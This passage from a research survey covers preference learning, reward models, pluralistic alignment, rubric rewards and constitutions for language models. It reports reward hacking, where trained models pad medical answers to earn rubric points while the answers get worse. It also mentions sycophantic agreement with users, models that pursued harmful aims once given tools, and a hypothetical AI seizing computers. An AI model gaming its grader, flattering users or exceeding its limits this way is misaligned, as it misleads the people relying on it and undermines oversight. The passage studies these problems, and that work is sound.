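To match these majorities, each draft would have to score $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, above the next one in the cycle, which is impossible because the three gaps must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three drafts the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. The scores would be the same if every rater had tossed a coin, even though every rater has a definite ranking. A language model trained on scores of this kind can't learn the cycle, because the scores don't record it.

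Comparisons also leave out how much a choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, and ask whether it should mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 of every 100 users are well off and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 unit to each of them, while it is worth 50 units to each of the other 20. Mentioning the grant gains 9.2 units per user on average, but the reward model learns only that 80% of users prefer answers without it.

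They prove that even unlimited comparisons can't, in general, recover which answer has the highest average value. The method does get the ranking right if the disagreement is random noise that affects every answer in the same way. (A pluralist may doubt that the 1 and the 50 belong on one scale at all, but the problem remains for someone who thinks they do.)

### An impossibility theorem

Perhaps a better rule could satisfy everyone. Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that none can. In their model, each group $g$ gives every action $a$ in every context $c$ a verdict $M_g(c,a)$, which is 1 if the action is acceptable and 0 if not. A *policy* $\pi$ gives each action a probability. It achieves universal moral alignment if every action it might take is acceptable to every group:

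$$\pi(a \mid c) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; M_g(c,a) = 1 \text{ for all } g.$$

They make three assumptions.

1. Each group has an internally consistent set of verdicts.
2. In at least one context, one group accepts an action that another group rejects.
3. At least one group accepts whatever the policy does. They add this so that a model can't succeed just by refusing to answer.

They conclude that no single policy can align with all the groups.

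The conclusion doesn't follow from the second assumption as written. Two groups may disagree about lying to the friend but both accept tactful silence, so a model that always recommends silence would satisfy both. The proposition describes the groups' moral frameworks as "irreconcilably disjoint" in some contexts, a much stronger condition. If it means that no action is acceptable to everyone, the theorem is true but nearly restates the condition. How often such contexts arise is an empirical question.

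Habib and colleagues also consider $N$ groups that each accept only one action, a different one for each group. If a policy divides its choices evenly between these actions, every group finds some of the policy's choices unacceptable. They derive the even split from the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, but that theorem is about when voters can gain by misreporting their preferences, and it doesn't imply an even split. Always taking one group's action would produce the same total acceptance and satisfy that group completely.

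They also give a graded version, in which each group values its own favourite action at 1 and every other action at $\varepsilon$, and needs an average value of at least $\tau$. An even split gives each group $\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)/N$, so compromise becomes harder as more groups share a single policy. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and $\tau$ is 0.5, two groups get 0.6 each and are satisfied, but three groups get only about 0.47 each and are dissatisfied.

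The theorem still allows several ways to handle disagreement. A model can satisfy everyone when there is an action they all find acceptable. Different groups can have different models, or one model can respond to who is asking. People can also agree on a procedure, perhaps with vetoes, and put up with some results they dislike. The ICML abstract of *Mission Impossible* recommends mechanisms of this sort, along with data that show disagreement. For example, raters could mark every answer they find acceptable instead of choosing a winner. In the case of the present, this might show that both sides find B acceptable.

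The theorem applies to people as well as machines. A human judge can't satisfy two groups who have no acceptable sentence in common, but few people conclude that judges should stop sentencing.

### Error and reasonable disagreement

Averaging works well when raters disagree because some misread the question or clicked the wrong button, but badly when two groups read both answers carefully and want different things. A developer therefore needs to know which kind of disagreement a dataset contains.

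For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes behind two public datasets. In MultiPref, four people judged each pair of answers, and they disagreed about which was better in 39% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, with three to five raters, the figure was 24%. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per case. Among the sampled disagreements in MultiPref, answer length played a part in 38%, an ambiguous request in 20% and aesthetic taste in 14%. Errors in the answers, which some raters may have missed or minded less, played a part in 14% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

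So carelessness doesn't explain most of this disagreement. Much of it isn't a conflict of basic values either, but a difference in preferences such as wanting shorter answers. The percentages are rough, because the three researchers who classified the same cases agreed only moderately about the causes. The standard release of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with the most disagreement, which in effect treats them as errors before training begins.

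To separate labelling errors from real variation, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, had raters explain their labels and then judge whether each explanation was a valid reason for its label. The labels described how one sentence bears on another, for example whether it follows from it. A label chosen for an invalid reason counted as an error, and several labels with valid reasons counted as real variation. GPT-4 was the best automatic method for finding the errors, though it did worse than people. For an apology or a poem, deciding whether a reason is valid also takes judgement, but people who disagree about the verdict may still accept each other's reasons as valid.

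Most preference datasets contain no reasons for the raters' choices. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) examines what choices alone can show. If raters split evenly between two answers, at least three situations could have produced the split.

| The raters | Two raters disagree | One rater changes her answer when asked again | Raters say "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
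| Each picks at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always pick A, half always pick B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A dataset of anonymous, forced choices contains only the first column of figures, so no analysis of it can distinguish the three cases. Asking some raters the same question twice separates lasting disagreement from noise, and a "no preference" button identifies the third case. This fix takes little extra work, but Saravanan and colleagues tested it only on synthetic data, and real raters may remember their first answer. Lasting disagreement can also come from error, since a rater with a false belief about a medicine will probably give the same wrong answer twice.

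Developers can't simply remove the unreliable raters, either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how consistently each rater in a dataset called PluriHarms judged related items. Most were more consistent than chance, but their consistency varied gradually, with no separate cluster of unreliable raters to remove.

### Confident scores and similar answers

Standard reward models mostly don't reflect this disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained several, some on majority votes and some on every individual vote, and found that they scored disputed pairs of answers about as far apart as pairs on which raters agreed. A model trained on MultiPref's majority votes gave its higher-scoring answer a 79% chance of winning where raters agreed, and a 66% chance even where most raters had called a tie.

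If a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, reinforcement learning will make a language model give that answer more often, which can make its answers more alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for this sameness in more than 70 language models. They sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and measured similarity with a program that converts texts to lists of numbers and compares them. Unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2 on this measure. For 79% of model and request pairs, the answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of the model Qwen produced the same sentence.

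In the best-known example, models were asked for a metaphor about time. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated this with 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but there were also many rarer images, including sculptors, pickpockets and glaciers. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

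Their main objection is that two answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so they can exceed the similarity threshold of 0.8 even if their ideas differ. Among pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, between 20% and 32% still exceeded 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Neither study collected human answers to the same requests, and people asked for a metaphor about time may well think of rivers too. Schaeffer and colleagues also increased the variety by changing the prompt, which suggests that the models could still produce the rarer answers. There is good evidence that models' answers to some requests are very similar, but it doesn't show that they are more alike than people's answers.

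Jiang and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. Preference training could contribute in the way just described, as could shared pretraining data or training models on one another's output.

They also collected 31,250 human judgements, 25 for each item, and compared them with the scores of reward models and of language models acting as judges. The scores matched the average human rating less well where raters disagreed and where the answers were about equally good. Part of the drop for equally good answers is unavoidable, because any scorer's correlation falls when there is less variation to predict. It would help to know how well one human rater predicts the other 24 on the same answers.

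### Keeping the spread of ratings

One remedy is to have the reward model predict both how high an answer's ratings will be and how much they will vary. In one version, the model gives each answer a bell curve of scores. The chance that a rater picks A over B then depends on the gap between the two means relative to the spread, as in the formula that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to models' choices.

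Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They did not tell the reward model which criterion each rater had used. Differences between the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data alone, 77% on the harmlessness data alone, and 53% on the combined data. The lower figure for the combined data showed that the method had detected missing information.

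Using this information was harder. They tried the reward models on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of the prompts. A model that predicted a distribution of scores for each answer did worse, at 32.1%, when they ranked answers by the average, and improved to 13.4% only when they ranked them by the very bottom of the distribution. The improvement came from being cautious about disputed answers, which makes sense for dangerous requests. The same caution would be a poor way to choose a poem, since a poem that no reader dislikes is likely to be bland.

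Later work makes the predicted distributions more accurate. Zhang and colleagues' version was 16 percentage points more likely than standard reward models to correctly tell a disputed pair from an agreed one. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that human ratings of an answer often fall into separate clusters, so a single bell curve may peak at a score that hardly anyone gave. Its method can predict several peaks, and did so more often for answers that polarised raters. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found that models trained on full distributions of ratings learned which items divide people, without being trained to predict the amount of disagreement.

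But a separate distribution for each answer doesn't capture how raters compare the three drafts of an apology. A third of raters rank each draft first, a third second and a third last, so all three distributions are identical. They show that raters disagree about each draft, but not that two thirds of raters prefer A to B. Working that out requires a record of which rater gave which rating.

### Modelling groups and individuals

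A developer can keep that record by fitting separate scores for groups or individuals. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) surveys such methods, including *jury learning*, in which a model learns to predict each rater's vote from the text, the rater's past votes and demographic information. The developer then chooses a jury and counts its predicted votes. This handles the three drafts correctly because it keeps three separate rankings. Somebody still has to choose the jury, but the choice is explicit.

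People within a group also disagree, so the original problem recurs on a smaller scale. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) examined models trained to give the opinions of particular groups. The training data kept each group's most popular answer and rejected all the others, including some that large minorities had chosen. One group combined divorced, separated and widowed people. Smaller groups would be more uniform, but each would have fewer respondents to learn from.

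An overall match can also hide errors about individual groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an invented example of two equal groups, where one chooses an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two figures still matches the population's overall rate of 50%, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

With individuals, the difficulty is learning enough about each person. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested whether reward models could pick the answer that suits a particular user. The best of the leading models, Gemini-3-Flash, scored below 76% in every subject area. Some models that knew nothing about the user still beat chance, presumably because people's tastes overlap. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compared six methods of personalising a reward model by using each to pick the best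 of 64 candidate texts. SynthesizeMe, which prompts a judge with a persona for the user, achieved only 1% to 2% of the possible improvement, and the same kind of judge did no worse without a persona. Other methods did better, so this result doesn't show that personalising reward models fails in general.

A reward model can predict a user's choices accurately without having learned anything specific to her. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) checks for this by comparing the user's own fitted scores with scores fitted to everyone and with those of another user picked at random. If the other user's scores predict her choices just as well, the method has learned nothing specific to her.

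### Pluralistic alignment

The remedies so far change how a reward model records disagreement. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen and colleagues ask what the language model should do with that disagreement. They name the three options that andreiski criticised for leaving out reasons: listing all the reasonable answers (*Overton pluralism*), adopting a perspective on request (*steerable pluralism*) and giving each answer as often as a population does (*distributional pluralism*).

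For the ugly present, an Overton-pluralistic model would set out the case for plain truth, for tactful silence and perhaps for the white lie. Someone has to decide which answers count as reasonable, so the disagreement shifts to which borderline answers to include. A steerable model would ask whether the user puts honesty or kindness first, which helps if she knows. A distributional model would recommend plain truth to 55% of users and silence to 45%. That might suit someone simulating an opinion survey, but a user who wants advice would get an answer picked by chance.

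Each kind of pluralism therefore needs its own test and a stated population. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works in and around the field up to October 2026 and found that only 29 specified both which kind of pluralism they meant and whose judgements counted as the standard. None of these tested whether a model covers the range of reasonable views within a particular country or social group.

Even then, matching answers may not be enough. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared models on the decisions of several organisations. In one field, models got about the same share of decisions right even though the reasoning of some followed the organisation's values much more closely than that of others. Such models could decide a new case differently.

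*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) raises a problem that all three definitions miss, because they concern a set of possible answers while a user sees one conversation. A model can represent every view across its users and still agree with whatever each user already believes. It might advise honesty to users who seem to value honesty, and kindness to users who seem to value kindness. Its answers would then match the population's views well, but no user would hear a reason to change their mind.

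## Written criteria that a model has to interpret

A developer who wants a chatbot to give users reasons against their own views can write that down as a criterion and reward answers that meet it. But something has to judge whether each answer meets it. Mathematics and code allow verifiable rewards, which a program can check, but most human work does not. Many tasks fall in between. For a question about a chart, for example, a program can check the number in the answer but not the explanation.

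### A list of criteria with points

Teachers have long marked essays with rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys how AI researchers adopted them, and distinguishes rubrics by how finely they divide up quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark, an analytic rubric rates several dimensions, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions. Atomic rubrics are convenient for training because each question leaves the grader relatively little to decide.

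Suppose a user asks for help with an apology to her sister for missing their mother's funeral. The rubric for this prompt gives 3 points for accepting responsibility and 2 for offering to do something about it, and it has a weight of −1 for making excuses. A second model, the grader, reads the apology and marks each criterion as met or unmet. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the marks into a reward between 0 and 1:

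$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. An apology that accepts responsibility, offers nothing and makes no excuses gets $(3+0+1)/6$, or 4/6. With an excuse added, it gets 3/6.

Other researchers divide the net points by the total of the positive weights, which gives 3/5 and 2/5 for the same two apologies. In GRPO, a common training method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the spread of the group's rewards. For any one rubric, each formula is a straight-line function of the other, so both lead to the same training, which depends instead on the weights and the grader's marks.

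Anisha Gunjal and colleagues named this approach in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). According to *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026), Gunjal's team generated each rubric from a reference answer, then trained models on either the rubric's weighted total or a single rating from a judge that had read the whole rubric. The team also called fixed weights brittle and left others to find ways to learn them.

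In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tried such training on a small model, Qwen3-4B. They took 402 prompts with complicated instructions, each with about seven criteria chosen by experts, and trained the model on four fifths of them. On the other 81 prompts, its average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of perfect scores rose from 21 to 30. These figures are probably a little high, because Rao and Callison-Burch used the same 81 prompts to pick the best of ten saved versions of the model. When they generated new answers and had a different model grade them, the gain was only 0.023, which could easily be chance. The model improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, and still failed some about content and facts.

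### What a total leaves out

Two answers can earn the same total for different reasons, and a model trained on totals gets the same reward for both. Yazdani and colleagues address this with a method from the theory of school tests. They assume that each answer has a quality $z$ and meets criterion $j$ with probability $\Phi(a_j(z-b_j))$, where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of meeting the criterion, and $a_j$ measures how sharply the criterion separates good answers from bad ones. A small network predicts $a_j$ and $b_j$ from the text of the prompt and the criterion. The reward is the value of $z$ that best fits the whole pattern of marks.

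For example, suppose three criteria carry equal points and separate answers equally well ($a_j = 1$), with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and that quality follows a standard bell curve before anyone sees the marks. An answer that misses only the hardest criterion gets a reward of about 0.34, and one that misses only the easiest gets about 0.25, although both have two thirds of the points. Good answers rarely miss an easy criterion, so missing one is stronger evidence of a poor answer than missing a hard one.

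Yazdani and colleagues found that this raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points for one model, compared with training on totals. For two other models, the differences were −0.2 and 0.1 points. They did one training run per condition, so even the 1.7-point gain may be partly luck, and meeting more criteria may not make the answers better in other ways. The method is perhaps more useful for saving time. By choosing the most informative criteria, they could judge half as many and still come within 0.1 points of ordinary training with all of them.

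The method assumes that a better answer is more likely to meet every criterion. This is plausible for an explanation in chemistry, but not for advice about an ugly present from a friend. There, an answer that meets a criterion for candour is often less likely to meet one for sparing the friend's feelings. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that several measures of quality could handle such trade-offs, but someone would still have to combine them.

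A weighted total also gives each criterion the same weight whatever else the answer contains. Dancy, a particularist, denies that moral reasons work this way. "I take full responsibility" is normally worth its 3 points, but not in a sarcastic apology, where it should get none.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with part of this problem by making some criteria essential. An answer that fails one essential criterion, or only partly meets two, gets zero reward however well it does on the rest. For the apology, this could mean that no offer of help makes up for denying responsibility. That seems right, and it doesn't require measuring the two on a common scale. But someone has to decide which criteria are essential, and essential criteria can still conflict.

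Yu and colleagues also use a program to check every criterion that a program can check. In their work on questions about images, a model extracts a value, such as a time, from the answer without seeing the correct value, and the program then compares the two. They don't allow a rubric to present a judgement as a check, for example by having the model decide whether a complicated claim is true and the program check that it wrote "true". On three sets of training data, their method averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher over 15 benchmarks than training on automatic checks alone. For each method, they reported the saved version that did best on those same benchmarks, so both methods' averages are somewhat inflated.

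### Scores that rise while answers get worse

A model is *reward hacking* when it raises its score without doing more of what the score was meant to measure. With a rubric, this can happen because the grader applies the criteria wrongly or because the criteria leave out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to separate these two causes.

One study trained a model on medical questions and another on science questions, each with a weak and a strong grader. A panel of three stronger models from different companies marked the answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with it on 92% of the criteria in both fields.

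Under the weak grader, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. The share of newly earned credits that all three panel members rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong grader, this share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The medical models were also evaluated on HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak grader peaked and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong grader kept improving.

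The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe what had gone wrong in each of the 53,447 wrongly credited cases, and sorted the descriptions.

| What the grader did | Share of cases | How it might look in an apology |
|---|---|---|
| Gave credit when the answer met only part of the criterion | 36.0% | It had to accept responsibility and offer help, but only accepted responsibility |
| Treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | The writer was sad about the funeral, so the grader assumed she accepted blame |
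| Accepted something related but different | 29.4% | It discussed responsibility in general |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was almost the same. A better grader therefore seems to make fewer mistakes, but of the same kinds.

The second problem, gaps in the criteria, remained even with the strong grader. With the rubrics, a panel of three models preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original's on 85.8% of prompts, but without them the same panel preferred the original's on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 0.85 lower for accuracy and 1.02 lower for overall quality.

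Mahmoud and colleagues think the weighting of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of the weight went to criteria for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% to criteria for being correct or leaving something out. Someone writing a rubric can list the facts that a good answer contains, but can't list every way an answer could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly.

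This is a correlation, and the researchers didn't test whether changing the weights would help. The judges without rubrics were also models, and the comparison with human experts covered individual criteria, not overall quality. So the evidence that the answers became worse comes from three models' ratings, which may favor brevity more than patients would. The fall in accuracy is harder to explain by such a preference.

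Adding a criterion against long answers might not help much, because graders may fail to apply it. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a grader on 100 artificial conversations with known labels. It caught 70% of the overly short replies but only 14% of the overly long ones. Rubric training doesn't always produce padding, though. In their training run, answers on the 81 prompts became a third shorter, perhaps because the prompts set precise requirements that extra text didn't help meet.

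Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about grading errors. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, they report that more accurate graders did not always produce better models. They trained models on medical, legal and financial questions with up to twelve different graders, and had three expensive models score the results. On one medical test, a model scored 0.46 after training with the grader Grok 4.20 and only 0.37 with GPT oss 20B, although GPT oss 20B agreed more closely with the expensive models. Training with an inexpensive grader, Gemma 4 26B, gave a score of 0.45.

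They then retrospectively tested two cheap ways of choosing a grader. On average, the results were 1.0 and 2.7 points below those from the best grader available, and the estimated cost of grading was about 99% lower than with the expensive models. In one setting, the cheaper choice lost 6.2 points. Very weak graders did real damage, and one left the smallest model worse than before training. A model graded by its own original version also ended up worse than before, even though this grader agreed fairly well with the expensive models.

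The two studies are compatible. Both find that very poor graders do harm, and the cheap graders that did well in the second study were good ones. But Plesner and colleagues measured success with rubrics too, so their scores could not show the decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found when the judges worked without rubrics.

### Constitutions and the specification trap

A rubric of this kind covers one prompt, while a constitution or model specification is meant to cover all prompts. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec. Mahmoud and colleagues trace rubric rewards back to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method that trains a model with a fixed set of general principles. The model writes an answer, criticises it against a principle such as "be honest", revises it, and is then trained on the revisions. General principles are less likely than a rubric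 to omit a whole topic, but they give much less guidance on any particular case.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no such document can be enough. A constitution that requires a model to be helpful and harmless, he points out, has only stated the conflict between the two. When a request is both useful and dangerous, the model has to decide which principle comes first, and it can't derive that decision from the principles. The same holds for reward models and for any other fixed representation of values. His argument combines three claims:

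1. Facts about what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose. Someone may pick one answer over another out of conviction, on a whim or by mistake, and the record looks the same.
2. Value pluralism is true, so no single scale represents values completely.
3. Any fixed statement of values will stop fitting the world, because AI systems themselves will create situations that its authors did not have in mind.

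Each of these problems has partial remedies, but Spizzirri thinks that each remedy requires solving one of the other problems. A developer can assign weights to conflicting values, but needs reasons for the weights, and records of people's choices can't supply those reasons. More records won't settle the matter if the values behind them really conflict, and even good weights go out of date.

The third claim resembles the point about open texture, except that here the system produces the unforeseen cases. Suppose a developer trains a model to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. Later models can give clear, convincing explanations that don't match what went on inside them. "Transparent" could now mean clear or faithful, a choice the document's writers hadn't needed to make. More human ratings may not help, since raters can't reliably tell which explanations are faithful.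 Spizzirri's other example is consent. Users may agree to something only because an assistant has built up their trust over months, and a rule that requires explicit approval doesn't cover this.

He considers three ways out of the trap. Developers could keep revising the document, but he says this only moves the trap. They could add rules for settling conflicts, but people disagree about those rules for the same reasons. Objective moral facts might exist, but developers would still need a way to know when a model had found them. He concludes that written values make models more helpful and less harmful, but can't by themselves produce good behaviour that lasts as systems gain new abilities and act more independently in unfamiliar situations.

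Most developers could probably accept a claim qualified by the words "by themselves". The stronger parts of the argument seem to prove too much, because they would also apply to medical ethics. It too relies on general principles that conflict, go out of date and need constant revision, and people don't usually conclude that doctors can't be ethical. Spizzirri agrees that people act on many values without a common scale for comparing them, and expects that a system whose values developed through interaction could too. If so, the lack of a scale doesn't prevent anyone from acting well, and the dispute is then whether training on a written document can produce that ability.

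He thinks it can't, because such training produces only an imitation of responding to moral reasons. He compares this to a table that lists the answer to 1 + 1, rather than a calculator that works it out. The two give the same results on everything in the table and differ elsewhere. But whether a trained model resembles the table or the calculator is an empirical question, and his paper is purely philosophical. He does cite experiments in which models that behaved well in conversation pursued harmful aims once they had tools and more independence. These are evidence that the models' good behaviour didn't carry over reliably, but not that it never could. He also admits that checking values that emerged from interaction would be at least as hard as checking written ones.

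### Practices instead of goals

In *After Orthogonality*, published in The Gradient, Peli Grietzer argues that rational people don't have goals and that rational AI systems shouldn't either. He says people act rationally when their actions fit into practices, which are networks of actions, dispositions, resources and standards for evaluating actions. In a healthy practice, actions that are good by its standards tend to lead to more such actions.

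Grietzer's main example is mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao lists many qualities that can make a piece of mathematics good, such as elegance, rigour and usefulness, and observes that work with one of them tends to lead to work with the others. Tao suspects that there may be a single notion of quality behind them all. Grietzer takes the connection as evidence that this broad notion picks out something real, whereas someone who thinks in terms of goals would probably conclude that good mathematics in the broad sense is only a means to the elegant proofs and strong theorems it produces. Grietzer thinks people reason as he does all the time, for instance when they defend research in quantum physics by mentioning the technology it led to, without meaning that only the technology matters.

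Grietzer's formula for such practices is "promote x x-ingly". For example, someone who cares about honesty promotes it honestly. A system that aims to maximise honesty in the world might tell a lie if it expected the lie to make many other people more honest, but a system that promotes honesty honestly would not. The same idea explains what went wrong with the padded medical answers. The trained model included items from the list because each one earned points, whereas a good doctor mentions a side effect because this patient needs to know about it.

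Grietzer also asks whether an AI devoted to mathematics might seize the world's computers to do more of it. He thinks the practice of mathematics plausibly has natural boundaries that rule this out, though he calls the issue nuanced. He suggests that AI that helps people could be like a couples' therapist, whose work is closely tied to the relationship without being part of it. He acknowledges that such a helper might still harm outsiders.

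Bad practices can sustain themselves too. In a feud, a well-executed act of revenge provokes the next one, and both families become better at it. Grietzer says that sustaining itself is only part of what makes mathematics good, and he wants virtues such as kindness to apply in every practice, which would presumably rule out feuds. Training such a system is also difficult. Reinforcement learning still needs a score, so a grader would have to recognise when a model is promoting honesty honestly, which takes at least as much judgement as marking against a rubric.

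A related view, the theory of appropriateness, holds that much of human thought and social behaviour is a kind of pattern completion, based on what people's culture has taught them to expect in a given situation. People lower their voices at a funeral and raise them at a football match, usually without consulting a rule. If this is right, a language model is less alien than it seems, because it also completes patterns learned from a culture. A constitution might then work more like a description of the situation than like a statute, by changing what behaviour counts as appropriate.

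The theory fits manners better than it fits moral criticism. What people expect can be wrong, and the critics who got women writers onto university syllabuses did something the universities did not expect. A model could also learn from the critics' arguments, since they are in its training data. But it could not tell when the critics were right just from knowing what is customary.

### Whether the reader supplies the judgement

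Defenders of written criteria can reply that a list of criteria may work well for a reader who already has judgement. Teachers, for example, mark essays with rubrics that would mean little to someone who had never read an essay. On this view, critics wrongly imagine the reader as a machine that only matches words, for which the list would be useless.

There is some evidence that written guidance helps a model a good deal. Rao and Callison-Burch had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, review ten scientific papers, and graded the reviews with a rubric. The reviews scored 0.17 with no guidance, 0.47 with one vague line and 0.82 with expert-written instructions. When another model rewrote the vague line after seeing which criteria the reviews had failed, the score rose to 0.85. A different grader, working with new reviews, gave 0.58 for the vague line, 0.74 for the rewritten instructions and 0.78 for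 the experts' version. The rewrite benefited from feedback based on the same rubric used for grading, but the experts' instructions also made a large difference.

The results also depend on which model applies the criteria. In another experiment, Rao and Callison-Burch had three models judge 80 conversations by the same six criteria. Gemini-3-Flash matched the reference labels 60.4% of the time, GPT-5.4-nano 51.0%, and Llama 3.1 8B only 19.4%. Presenting the criteria differently, for example by leaving out worked examples, usually changed these figures by less than five percentage points. When two stronger models graded research reports, they disagreed on about 14% to 15% of the criteria about lists or depth, and on about 28% of those about critical analysis. Written criteria seem to depend more on the model's interpretation when they describe something that takes more judgement to assess.

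*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) relies even more on its reader, a judge model. The judge receives a general guide to writing rubrics, called a meta-rubric. For each pair of answers, it identifies how they differ, writes criteria and weights based on those differences, and scores the first answer against the second from −2 to 2 on each criterion. A program then takes the weighted average. Suppose the first answer about the ugly present is slightly more honest than the second but much less kind, and the judge gives honesty a weight of 3 and kindness a weight of 1. The average is $(3 \times 1 + 1 \times (-2))/4 = 0.25$, so the more honest answer wins. With equal weights it would lose. The judge chooses the weights case by case, as pluralists say people have to.

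Jia and colleagues report better results on four benchmarks than earlier systems achieved, without specially training the judge. They stress that all the principles are in text that people can read and edit, which is an advantage over a reward model. Experts wrote the first version of the general guide, but a program then tried adding, deleting and changing criteria. It kept the versions that led a judge model to agree most often with human preferences on about 2,000 pairs of answers. The general guide is therefore partly a statement of principles and partly whatever wording gets this kind of model to agree with people, so a different model might need different wording.

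Having a model with judgement interpret the criteria doesn't end the regress of rules for applying rules, because the model has to interpret those further rules too. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the instructions told the grader to mark a criterion as met only if every part of it was met. The grader's most common mistake was still to mark a criterion as met when only part of it was. Another instruction might reduce the number of mistakes, but the model would have to apply that one as well.

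People also rely on training, not further rules, to apply a rule, so moving the regress is not in itself a failure. The best models already seem to interpret individual criteria carefully. In a study by Plesner and colleagues, two human experts reviewed 50 verdicts by Claude Opus 4.6 and neither found a mistake, although the sample is small and provides little evidence about hard cases.

But if the model supplies the judgement, reading its constitution isn't enough to find out how it will behave. Someone has to test it on cases, and people have to decide what it should have done in each one. Using another model to decide is cheaper, but if both models learned from similar text, they may agree because they misread a principle in the same way. A new model may also interpret the same constitution differently, so a developer who trains one on last year's constitution has to rerun the old cases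 to find any decisions that have changed.

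## How current models judge moral, legal and literary cases

Researchers who test a model on cases first have to decide what counts as a good answer. They have used at least four standards: agreement with most people, approval by readers, good reasons, and a verdict that stays the same when the case is reworded. A model can meet one of these and fail another. For example, it might advise a user to thank her friend for an ugly present, as most people would, but give a bad reason, or change its advice when she writes "gift" instead of "present".

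### Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI opened a website called Delphi, where visitors could describe a situation in a few words and get a moral verdict such as "it's rude". *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes how the system was made by fine-tuning a language model on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, mostly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. Delphi's verdicts took account of context. For example, Delphi judged that killing a bear was wrong, that killing a bear to save a child was okay, and that killing a bear to please a child was wrong.

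The main test measured agreement with ordinary people. For each of 1,000 new examples, three crowdworkers judged whether Delphi's answer was plausible, and the majority decided. Delphi's answers passed 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2020. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report 79.5% for the later GPT-4 and conclude that general training does not fully teach a model to predict moral judgements.

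That conclusion may be too strong. Delphi had trained on the same kind of examples as the test, and GPT-3 reached 82.8% when its prompt included solved examples. In another comparison, Delphi reached 86.9% after training on fewer than 2,000 judgements, a thousandth of the data, and 93.2% after training on all of it. Both results suggest that the models had already learned much of what they needed from ordinary text.

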